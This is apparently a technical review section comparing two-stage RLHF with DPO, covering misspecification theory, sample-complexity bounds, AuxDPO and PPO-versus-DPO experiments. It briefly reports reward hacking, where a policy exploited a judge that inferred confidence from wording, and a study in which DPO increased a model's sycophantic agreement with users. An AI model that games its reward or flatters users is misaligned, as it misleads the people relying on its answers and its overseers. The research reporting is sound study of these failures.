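Inspecting rewards directly can reveal differences that accuracy tests miss, and this works for implicit rewards too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) ranks single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. With an implicit reward calculated from Llama 3.2 3B and a Gemma 2 model, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" last, meaning that Llama favoured "Freedom" and Gemma favoured "Love". The result was the same for all three sizes of Gemma.

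## How model capacity and limited data favour one method or the other

As explained earlier, two-stage RLHF and DPO would reach the same policy if comparisons were unlimited, both models could represent what they have to learn, and training fitted them exactly. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, remove these assumptions one at a time. They score a policy by the penalised objective behind both methods, calculated with the true reward.

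A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can represent what it has to learn. The table shows which method gives the better policy when comparisons are unlimited.

| | Adequate reward model | Misspecified reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate policy | Both reach the best policy | DPO is at least as good |
| Misspecified policy | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

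### Limited models with unlimited comparisons

A small example shows why RLHF has an advantage when the policy is limited. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the reference policy produces each a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable number, $x$, and its logits for the three responses are $x/2$, $-x/2$ and 0. It can therefore make one good response more likely only by making the other less likely.

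With β = 0.1, an explicit reward model learns the three rewards, and reinforcement learning then moves $x$ until the policy writes one of the good responses almost every time. This policy scores 0.89. In DPO, comparisons of the first response with the bad one push $x$ up, and comparisons of the second response with the bad one push it down equally hard, so the policy stays where it started and scores 0.67. Setting $x$ to zero best predicts people's choices, although other values earn more reward.

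Now suppose the policy can represent anything, but the reward model has to give the bad response the average of the two good responses' rewards. The best fit gives all three the same reward, so reinforcement learning leaves the policy unchanged, with a score of 0.67. DPO finds the best policy, which divides nearly all its probability between the two good responses and scores 0.96.

When both models are limited, the result depends on how each is limited. If the reward model can express exactly the same reward differences as the policy's implicit reward, both methods fit the same reward and produce the same policy, as Swamy and colleagues had already proved. Otherwise either method can win. Shi and colleagues conclude that the method with the better learned reward gives the better policy, but one of their examples shows that "better" can't simply mean more accurate on comparisons. In that example,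 the policy has the same limits as before and the reward model can only output 0.1, −0.1 and 0. The reward model wrongly gives the two good responses different rewards, so it predicts people's choices less well than DPO's implicit reward, which treats all three responses as equal. But it breaks the tie between the good responses, and the resulting policy scores 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO.

Collecting new comparisons during training, as online DPO does, helps only in some of these cases. In a version of the first example with larger rewards, online DPO left the policy unchanged, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates follow the penalised objective. It helped in an example where both models had the same limits and the rewards were 24, 12 and 0. Ordinary DPO, and therefore two-stage RLHF, produced a policy that wrote the best response 59% of the time. Online DPO raised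 this to 87%, the most the policy could represent. Comparisons of the second-best response with the worst shift probability away from the best one, and such pairs become rare once the policy mostly writes the best response. But online DPO also receives new labels, and a reward model retrained on new comparisons might improve too.

To test these predictions, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters, on a safety dataset. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as the "true" reward. In some runs, they limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers. RLHF used either the true reward or a weak reward model in which they trained only the last block and the output layer. Over three random seeds, RLHF beat online DPO when the policy was limited and RLHF used the true reward. Online DPO won when RLHF used the weak reward model, whether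 or not the policy was limited.

These results match the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of capacity. The weak reward model learned from the dataset's own safety labels, which may differ from the judgments of the harmlessness model that scored the results. With the true reward and an unrestricted policy, RLHF also began to outperform online DPO as the researchers scaled the reward up, although both methods have the same optimum in that case. The researchers explain that online DPO's loss only approximates the penalised objective, and the approximation gets worse as rewards grow.

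### The cost of learning values implicitly

A policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size because it has more to learn. An explicit reward model needs to learn only how good each finished response is. The best policy's probability for a token also depends on the value of the partial response ending in that token, which in turn depends on both the reward and how likely the reference policy is to write each possible continuation.

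In the two-token example, a reward model has to learn one fact, that Ag is worth 2.20 more than any other response. A DPO policy also has to learn how valuable A is as an opening. With β = 1, that depends on how often the reference policy follows A with g:

| Reference policy's probability of g after A | Value of A | Best policy's probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 64% |
| 50% | 1.61 | 83% |
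| 90% | 2.10 | 89% |

The annotators' preferences, and the reward that explains them, are the same in every row. DPO can credit individual tokens only because it also learns a value function, which takes extra capacity and data. Shi and colleagues call this burden the "curse of value function". A reward model doesn't have to learn a value function, which they suggest is why developers can often use a small reward model with a much larger policy. OpenAI, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

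Two-stage RLHF also has to learn values, since PPO's value network estimates them and the final policy has to reflect them. But PPO learns them from responses that the policy generates and the reward model scores, whereas DPO has to learn them from human comparisons. The two-stage method therefore uses computation in place of some human labels. The theoretical comparison leaves out that computation because it assumes that the reinforcement-learning stage finds the best policy for the learned reward.

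### A sparse reward with two tokens

Shi and colleagues then measure this disadvantage when comparisons are limited. In their example, $d$ features describe the first of two tokens, but only $k$ of them directly affect the reward. The rest of the reward depends on a single feature of the two tokens together, which they construct to include a weighted sum of all $d$ features of the first token.

The reward model gets this weighted sum as part of its input, so it has to find only the $k$ direct effects. DPO has to learn the value of the first token, which includes the expected reward from the second and therefore depends on all $d$ features. In symbols, the weights that each method has to learn for the first token are

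$$\theta_{\text{reward}} = w_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{DPO}} = w_{\text{sparse}} + w_{\text{dense}},$$

where $w_{\text{sparse}}$ has only $k$ nonzero entries and $w_{\text{dense}}$ can have $d$.

The error is the squared difference between the true and learned reward gaps, averaged over the compared pairs. With $n$ comparisons, it shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{k \log d}{n} \ \text{ for the reward model}, \qquad \frac{d}{n} \ \text{ for DPO}.$$

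With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, so the reward model would need roughly one fourteenth as many comparisons as the policy to reach the same error, ignoring constants. The gap arises because the policy generates one token at a time. If both models instead scored each response as a single choice using the same features, they would learn the same weights and need the same amount of data.

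The proof has several limits. It gives both methods the correct weights for the second token, uses only responses that repeat the first token, and doesn't extend to three or more tokens. More importantly, the reward model achieves the low error only by searching for a solution with at most $k$ nonzero weights. Ordinary reward-model training doesn't do this search, and its guarantee in this example is $d/n$, the same as DPO's.

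An exact search over all sets of $k$ features is also impractical when there are many features. A more efficient method penalises the total size of the weights, and its error bound is $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and in that range the efficient method's bound is weaker than DPO's. The efficient method may still have a lower error than DPO, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

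The lower limit for DPO also treats $w_{\text{dense}}$ as unknown, but in the example a developer could calculate it from the known features and the reference policy, then search for a sparse correction. DPO modified in this way would seem to need as little data as the reward model.

The sparsity of real rewards also matters. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Yao and colleagues that a good reward model could rely on 4.2% to 7.5% of a frozen model's features. At that sparsity, the two formulas would differ by a factor of only about 1.6 to 2.9 for a hidden representation with 4,096 features, a common size.

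In an experiment with GPT-2-large, Shi and colleagues trained explicit and implicit rewards on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, using labels for overall quality and for safety. With both kinds of label, the explicit reward did better when comparisons were scarce. The experiment can't distinguish between two explanations that fit this result: the argument about values, and Razin and colleagues' explanation that implicit rewards depend too much on exact tokens.

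### When one pair dominates the comparisons

If the policy is misspecified, the result of DPO also depends on which responses people compare most often. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO fits an implicit reward so that its predicted choice probabilities are as close as possible to the true ones, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. The weights don't matter if the policy can represent the true reward, because it can then match every pair exactly. Otherwise, DPO loses accuracy on rare pairs in order to fit common ones.

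In their example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the second is best. The policy's probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and the reference policy has $\theta = 0$. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. The data contains 50 comparisons of the first response with the third, but only 5 of each of the other two pairs.

People prefer the first response to the third 73% of the time, and DPO has to raise θ to fit this common pair. Comparisons involving the best response favour a lower θ but are too rare to outweigh it. The table shows the results with β = 1 when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

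| Policy | First response (reward 1) | Second response (reward 2) | Third response (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, 5, 5 and 50 comparisons | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons of each pair | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| Best policy of this form | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

With unbalanced data, DPO makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward below its starting value. This happens even though the labels have no noise, the reference policy covers every response, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss. More comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't help. The outcome is worse than in the example by Shi and colleagues, where DPO only fails to improve the policy.

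An explicit reward model with a separate score for each response would learn 1, 2 and 0 from either dataset, and reinforcement learning could then find the best policy. But this advantage comes from the reward model's greater flexibility, because a reward model limited to scores of θ, −θ and 0 would make the same mistake as DPO.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives DPO some of the flexibility of a separate reward model. It adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of every response in the training data:

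$$-\ln \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-) + \delta^+ - \delta^-\big).$$

Without a restriction, these numbers could explain all the preferences by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\, \nabla \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

The left side is the policy gradient at the reference policy with δ as the reward. Setting it to zero restricts δ to the part of the reward that wouldn't move the policy from its starting point, so the policy has to account for the rest.

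In the three-response example, the restriction forces δ to be the same for the first two responses. With θ = −0.5, the implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding a δ of 1.5 for the first two responses and 0 for the third gives 1, 2 and 0. These values fit every pair exactly, so the number of comparisons per pair no longer matters. With either dataset, the policy writes the best response 51% of the time and earns an average reward of 1.20.

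This is still below the 1.42 that the best policy of this form earns with β = 1. The derivation assumes the policy stays close to the reference policy, which is accurate only when β is large.

For large language models, AuxDPO replaces the exact restriction with a penalty computed on each batch. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B either on UltraFeedback's general preferences or on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. They then measured the percentage of MMLU-Pro questions the model answered correctly. The starting model scored 25.4%. DPOP is the loss that Pal and colleagues designed to keep preferred responses likely.

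| Training data | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO also beat DPO with two smaller models on tests of whether the policy gave the preferred response a higher score. Its lead was especially clear in further experiments where the researchers trained only the last block of the network or a small set of added weights, as we'd expect if limited capacity causes DPO's errors.

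However, the evidence for that explanation is incomplete. The added numbers could also absorb the effect of mislabelled pairs on the policy, which would help even a policy with enough capacity. Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO to match two-stage RLHF, but their language-model experiments don't include two-stage RLHF. AuxDPO also reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the graphics processors, 81 GiB compared with 26 GiB.

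### Feature counts, sample size and β

An earlier analysis is more favourable to DPO. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and that the policy's logits are a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. They measure how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy, without subtracting the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Both methods lose some reward because of that penalty. The loss from having only $n$ comparisons is roughly

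$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \ \text{ for two-stage RLHF}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \ \text{ for DPO}.$$

Suppose both methods use 100 features and β is 0.1. Ignoring constants, the formulas give RLHF a loss of 0.32 and DPO a loss of 1 with 1,000 comparisons. The losses are equal at 10,000 comparisons, and at 100,000 DPO's is lower, at 0.01 against 0.03 for RLHF. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better with little data and DPO with a lot, if the penalty adds a similar amount to each method's loss.

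That conclusion conflicts with the equivalence described earlier. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, both methods solve the same logistic regression and produce the same policy, provided that limits on the size of the weights don't interfere. Neither method can then have a real advantage at any sample size, so the crossover must come from how the proofs bound the loss. Shi and colleagues likewise find no difference in data needs in this setting. They find a gap only when the policy has to learn values for partial responses. The main analysis by Nika and colleagues leaves out this case because it treats each response as one choice.

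DPO's advantage in the formulas also disappears if the developer tunes β. A smaller β reduces the reward lost to the penalty but increases DPO's error from limited data. The best compromise is a β proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes DPO's loss $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, the same form as RLHF's. The comparison then depends on the number of features. Nika and colleagues expect the reward to need fewer features than the policy in tasks with many steps, which favours RLHF. This agrees with the argument about the difficulty of learning values.

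The analyses also agree that an inadequate reward model favours DPO. If the closest available reward differs from the true one by up to ε, the bound for RLHF includes an extra loss of 2ε that more data can't remove. Nika and colleagues show that DPO can shrink the corresponding term by lowering β as the data grows. But β can't be lowered indefinitely, because the best policy's weights grow in proportion to 1/β and the proof caps their size.

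Their guarantee for DPO also assumes that the policy can represent the best penalised policy. Gopalan and colleagues find that without this assumption, DPO can perform worse than the reference policy even with unlimited data. A developer whose policy has limited capacity may therefore benefit more from balancing the comparisons across pairs than from collecting more of them.

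## Comparing the policies that the two methods produce

PPO with an explicit reward model differs from ordinary DPO in three ways. It uses a different form of reward, it trains on responses newly sampled from the policy, and it can give tokens in the same response different credit. If PPO produces the better policy, any of these differences could be the reason. Model capacity and the number of comparisons can also matter, as Shi and colleagues showed.

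### PPO and DPO in 2024

In early 2024, models trained with DPO often led academic benchmarks, while the best-known chatbots were trained with two-stage RLHF. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, using Llama 2 7B for dialogue and Code Llama 34B for programming. They also tested iterative DPO, which in each round samples responses from the policy, labels them and trains on the new pairs.

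| Task and measure | Starting model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety dialogue, safe replies | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety dialogue, helpfulness relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory programming problems | 38.6% | | 34.2% | 44.4% |
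| CodeContest, competition problems | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On general dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. The programming experiments used test results instead of a learned reward. PPO received a reward of 10 for each solution that passed every test, and the test results also determined the labels on the pairs for iterative DPO. On CodeContest, a model trained with ordinary DPO on the dataset's correct and incorrect programs ended up writing meaningless code, which looks like a severe case of likelihood displacement.

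A simpler explanation for DPO's low helpfulness on the safety data is that Xu and colleagues removed the examples of helpfulness from its training data. These were the pairs in which both replies were safe and the more helpful one counted as preferred. Removing them raised the share of safe replies from 80.8% to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness from +2.46 to −2.86. The paper reports this filtering only for DPO, so the table compares PPO with a version of DPO trained without these pairs.

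PPO needed careful tuning. With small batches, it solved 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the starting model's share. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy to 44.4%. The last change also loosens the penalty for moving away from the original model, so the tuned PPO no longer optimises the objective from which DPO is derived.

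Xu and colleagues also prove that DPO can produce every policy that PPO can, and some that PPO can't. In their example, the reference policy never writes a certain response, and no comparison includes it. DPO may give that response a probability of 90%, while PPO's penalty rules it out. But language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero. If the response had even a small probability under the reference policy, an explicit reward model could wrongly score it highly, and PPO could favour it too.

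In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller gap. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both methods, and tested the policies on 11 benchmarks. The table shows PPO's average lead over DPO in points.

| Factual knowledge | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall |
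|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO's lead on safety comes from a single dataset, collected from users of the Chatbot Arena website. Training on that data lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by at most 0.7 points. PPO's policies wrote out their reasoning more often, which may explain part of their lead on reasoning.

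The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. DPO's overall average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Better reward models helped less than expected. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the RewardBench score from 61.0 to 73.6, but the policy's average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that gain came from school mathematics.

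PPO can also train on prompts without any comparisons. With the large reward model and prompts from a school mathematics dataset, math accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. But PPO took three days to train the policy and about ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Ivison and colleagues sped up PPO by sampling responses in larger batches, which meant the policy trained on some slightly outdated responses. This cut training time from 60 hours to 12 but lowered the average score from 61.7 to 61.1, a drop almost as large as PPO's average lead over DPO.

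### Published recipes in 2025 and 2026

Some developers now use DPO and then reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) applies DPO after supervised fine-tuning, partly to improve reasoning. Many of its preference pairs come from "delta learning", which matches a response with a deliberately worse one, on the view that the difference between them matters more than the quality of either. The last stage is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the same three stages for the earlier OLMo 2, with a rule-based checker in place of a learned reward model.

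Direct training on such pairs can teach a model unintended behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agreed with users' views. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The rate was lower when DPO used only pairs judged by a GPT model than when it used only delta-learning pairs.

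DeepSeek trained its January 2025 reasoning model, R1-Zero, with GRPO and rule-based rewards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) says the team avoided a neural reward model because the model being trained might learn to exploit its errors during large-scale training. The recipe in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) consists of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes responses and learns to match a teacher model's token probabilities on them. Its developers attribute essentially all of the gains to better training tasks and environments, and none to new algorithms.

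Learned rewards remain useful for qualities that a program can't check. For its Beam model, the company Reflection trained one teacher for helpfulness, accuracy and safety using programmatic checks, judge models with written criteria, and generative reward models calibrated to human judgements. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes an initial reward that favoured confident correct answers over hedged ones. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. The developers switched to a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one.

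These recipes don't show whether an explicit reward learned from comparisons produces a better policy than an implicit one, because the reinforcement-learning stage often uses feedback from a source other than comparisons.

### Why the policies should be the same

Swamy and colleagues ask why a two-stage method should do better. The reward model learns only from the comparisons, so its labels for new responses add no new human judgements.

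They prove that, under ideal conditions, the second stage simply returns to the policy that direct training would have found. Suppose that the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy, whose reward for a response is its log-probability. Both methods then minimise the same loss over the same set of functions. If direct training finds the policy $\hat\pi$, the reward model learns the reward $\ln \hat\pi(y \mid x)$. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, in place of the usual penalty, maximises

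$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\ln \hat\pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi),$$

which is highest when $\pi = \hat\pi$. This holds for any number of comparisons and any choice of pairs, as long as both stages reach their exact optimum. With a reference policy, the proof also requires the policy to be able to represent the best fit to the data.

In the two-token example, DPO's implicit reward is +1.10 for Ag and −1.10 for each other response. Reinforcement learning on these rewards with β = 1 multiplies Ag's reference probability of 25% by 3 and divides each of the others by 3. This gives 75% for Ag and 8.3% for each other response, which is the same policy that DPO produced.

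### The summarisation experiment

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries to see where practice departs from this theorem. They used DPO throughout, so the comparison doesn't depend on how well they tuned PPO. They started the reward model from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, added one linear layer, and trained it on the same comparisons.

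Offline DPO trained directly on the human comparisons. For online DPO, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the explicit reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Both methods used the same number of updates and the same training settings. GPT-4o preferred the online policy's summaries more often, with a lead of 10 to 12 percentage points whether the researchers used all the comparisons or a fraction of them.

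A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and it helped more than a second pass of offline DPO did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the online round used the offline policy as its new reference, while the second offline pass kept the old one. A new reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, much as a smaller β would. However, the online round also improved an objective that combines fit to the human comparisons with distance from the reference policy, so the gain isn't limited to GPT-4o's judgments.

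Both versions use DPO, so better credit assignment within a response can't explain the gap. They still differ in where the responses come from, who labels them, and how far apart they are in quality. Choosing the best and worst of 25 responses gives a stronger contrast than a typical human comparison.

### Explanations that Swamy and colleagues doubt

Swamy and colleagues object to earlier researchers' conclusion, reached after ruling out other explanations, that new samples are valuable in themselves. A reward model trained on the old data labels the new samples, so they add no information about people's preferences. In principle, a developer could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling from the policy at all. But real training might still use the existing information better when it includes the policy's own mistakes.

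**Offline training doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference policy.** DPO provably needs comparisons covering more of the possible responses than online methods do. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but they point out that adding an explicit divergence penalty to DPO doesn't fully close it, and that SimPO works well without a reference policy. They also note that both versions in their experiment use the same penalty. This last argument is weak, because DPO's loss restrains the policy only through the responses in its data, and those responses differ between the two versions.

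One hypothesis is that online training is an easier optimisation problem, because redundant examples can make a solution easier to find, as extra digits do in a Sudoku puzzle that already has only one solution. To test this, the researchers added prompts from the fine-tuning dataset, which nearly tripled the number of online training pairs. The win rate hardly changed. This counts against the idea that more samples help, but all the samples came from the policy at the start of the round, so the test doesn't show whether fresher samples would help.

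**Reward models benefit more from varied data.** The human comparisons covered summaries from many policies. The researchers replaced them with pairs written only by the starting policy and labelled by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO still improved the offline policy, so that benefit doesn't require varied data. But with both versions now training on responses from the same policy, online DPO from the starting policy only matched offline DPO, which suggests that much of its original lead came from the source of the responses.

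**Explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses.** Swamy and colleagues compared an explicit reward model with two rewards computed from token log-probabilities (DPO's implicit reward and a version without the reference policy). On held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data, the explicit model was the most accurate and DPO's reward the least. The order was the same when they used the rewards to pick the best of many new summaries. Since the gap also exists on familiar data, poor generalisation to unfamiliar responses can't be its only cause.

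The implicit reward is restricted because each token's reward has to be a log-probability. The researchers conclude that forcing a reward to split over tokens makes it less accurate, but an explicit model can also give every token a reward, and if it reads all the preceding text, it can put the whole score on the last token without losing any accuracy. The explicit model also trained with a learning rate ten times higher than the DPO model's and batches half the size, so it made twice as many updates in one pass. The lower learning rate produced better DPO policies, but it may not have produced the most accurate implicit rewards.

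### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing a good one. In a maze, a reward model only has to learn that routes reaching the exit without crossing a wall are better than all others, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. If simpler functions take less data to learn, the reward model can learn this rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning can then use it to find the policy. This two-stage method searches only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies.

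This restricted search would provably give direct training the same result as two-stage RLHF if reinforcement learning is exact and the simple rewards include the restricted policy's implicit reward. The only known way to impose the restriction is to learn the reward first.

As evidence that summaries are easy to judge, they report that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one did no better. They then tried two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing.

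In one experiment, the policy wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. Online DPO improved the offline policy's win rate by at most about one point. This fits the explanation, but the explanation based on coverage also predicts a smaller gap, because the comparisons can miss fewer possible responses when responses are shorter.

In the other experiment, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a summary written by a person. A reward model would have to memorise the human summaries to calculate this score, and a model that had memorised them could write them out. Online DPO gave no improvement, but a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy could still improve. However, the reward model may have learned such an arbitrary measure badly, and poor labels would make online training useless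 whichever explanation is correct.

The explanation also predicts that the gap would vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then completely determine the best policy. Instead, the lead holds steady at 10 to 12 points. Swamy and colleagues reply that even the full dataset may be far too small. That is possible, but then the experiment can't test the prediction.

### Ranking responses without being able to write them

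Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, which contradicts a related claim that implicit rewards are less accurate because the model has to learn to do both. An implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed from the reference policy, so a correct response can have a high reward and still be very unlikely.

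Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, and training multiplies the probability of every correct response relative to every incorrect one by 9. With β = 1, the implicit reward of each correct response is then higher than that of each incorrect one by ln 9, or 2.20, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the correct response a 90% chance of being preferred. The implicit reward ranks every correct response above every incorrect one, but the policy still solves the problem fewer than once in 100,000 attempts. In general, a reward difference of δ requires the total probability of correct responses to grow by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

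Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard unless P = NP. Each prompt described a network, the preferred response was a valid cycle, and the rejected response was an invalid ordering of the same points. They trained both types of reward model from Pythia 1B.

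| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Valid cycles written | | 0 |

The implicit model ranked routes slightly better than the explicit one, but it never wrote a valid cycle, even for networks in its training data. This refutes the claim that an implicit reward must be able to generate correct responses before it can rank them. It also weakens part of the argument by Swamy and colleagues, who attribute the lower accuracy of token-based rewards to the difficulty of learning a policy. Reliance on exact wording, which Razin and colleagues demonstrated with paraphrases, could cause the same gap in accuracy.

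The result is consistent with the claim that a two-stage method finds better policies from limited data. That claim is about the responses a policy writes, and this policy couldn't do the task even though its implicit reward was almost perfect. An explicit reward model might not have led to a better policy either, because reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce if the starting policy never writes a valid cycle.

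Summarisation also avoids much of the difficulty of learning values. In the proof's construction, the implicit reward of a partial route depends on how likely the reference policy is to complete it. If the policy almost never completes a route, most partial routes have nearly the same value, and there is little to learn until the route is almost finished. In summarisation, the reference policy often completes a good opening well, so the values of partial summaries vary much more.

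### Separating the three differences

The table sorts experiments by what differed between the two policies. It includes the earlier test in which Lin and colleagues used either an explicit or an implicit reward to rank a policy's answers, and the one in which Zhong and colleagues gave the same DPO-based rewards either at each token or at the end.

| Comparison | Source of reward or labels | Responses used in training | Credit within a response | Result |
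|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, PPO and DPO | Different | New and fixed | Different | 0.7 points better with PPO |
| Swamy and colleagues, online and offline DPO | Different | New and fixed | Same method | 10 to 12 points better online |
| Lin and colleagues, explicit and implicit labels | Different | New in both | Same method | 13.86% and 11.13% win rates |
| Xu and colleagues, PPO and iterative DPO on APPS | Test cases in both | Mostly new in both | Different | 44.4% and 34.2% solved |
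| Zhong and colleagues, token rewards and delayed rewards | Same total | New in both | Different | 27.0% and 21.1% win rates |

The test by Lin and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the reward's form, and it found an advantage of 2.7 points for the explicit model with one small policy. The programming comparison uses no learned reward, so the form of the reward can't explain PPO's lead. Credit assignment might, but the two methods also have different losses, and some of iterative DPO's training data didn't come from the policy. When the policy failed to write any correct program, iterative DPO used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response.

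On general dialogue, iterative DPO used a learned reward model to label the policy's own responses. This closed about three fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO on the separate reward model's score. The effect was smaller when GPT-4 judged the responses, with DPO winning 53% of comparisons against the starting model, iterative DPO 54% and PPO 58%.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of online sampling. Swamy and colleagues come closest. They sampled several summaries from a DPO policy and selected the one with the highest implicit reward. This raised the win rate, although selecting with an explicit reward model gave better summaries. They didn't train on the selected summaries. Repeating their online experiment with the implicit reward as the labeller would show how much of the 10 to 12 points comes from new responses and how much from the explicit reward.
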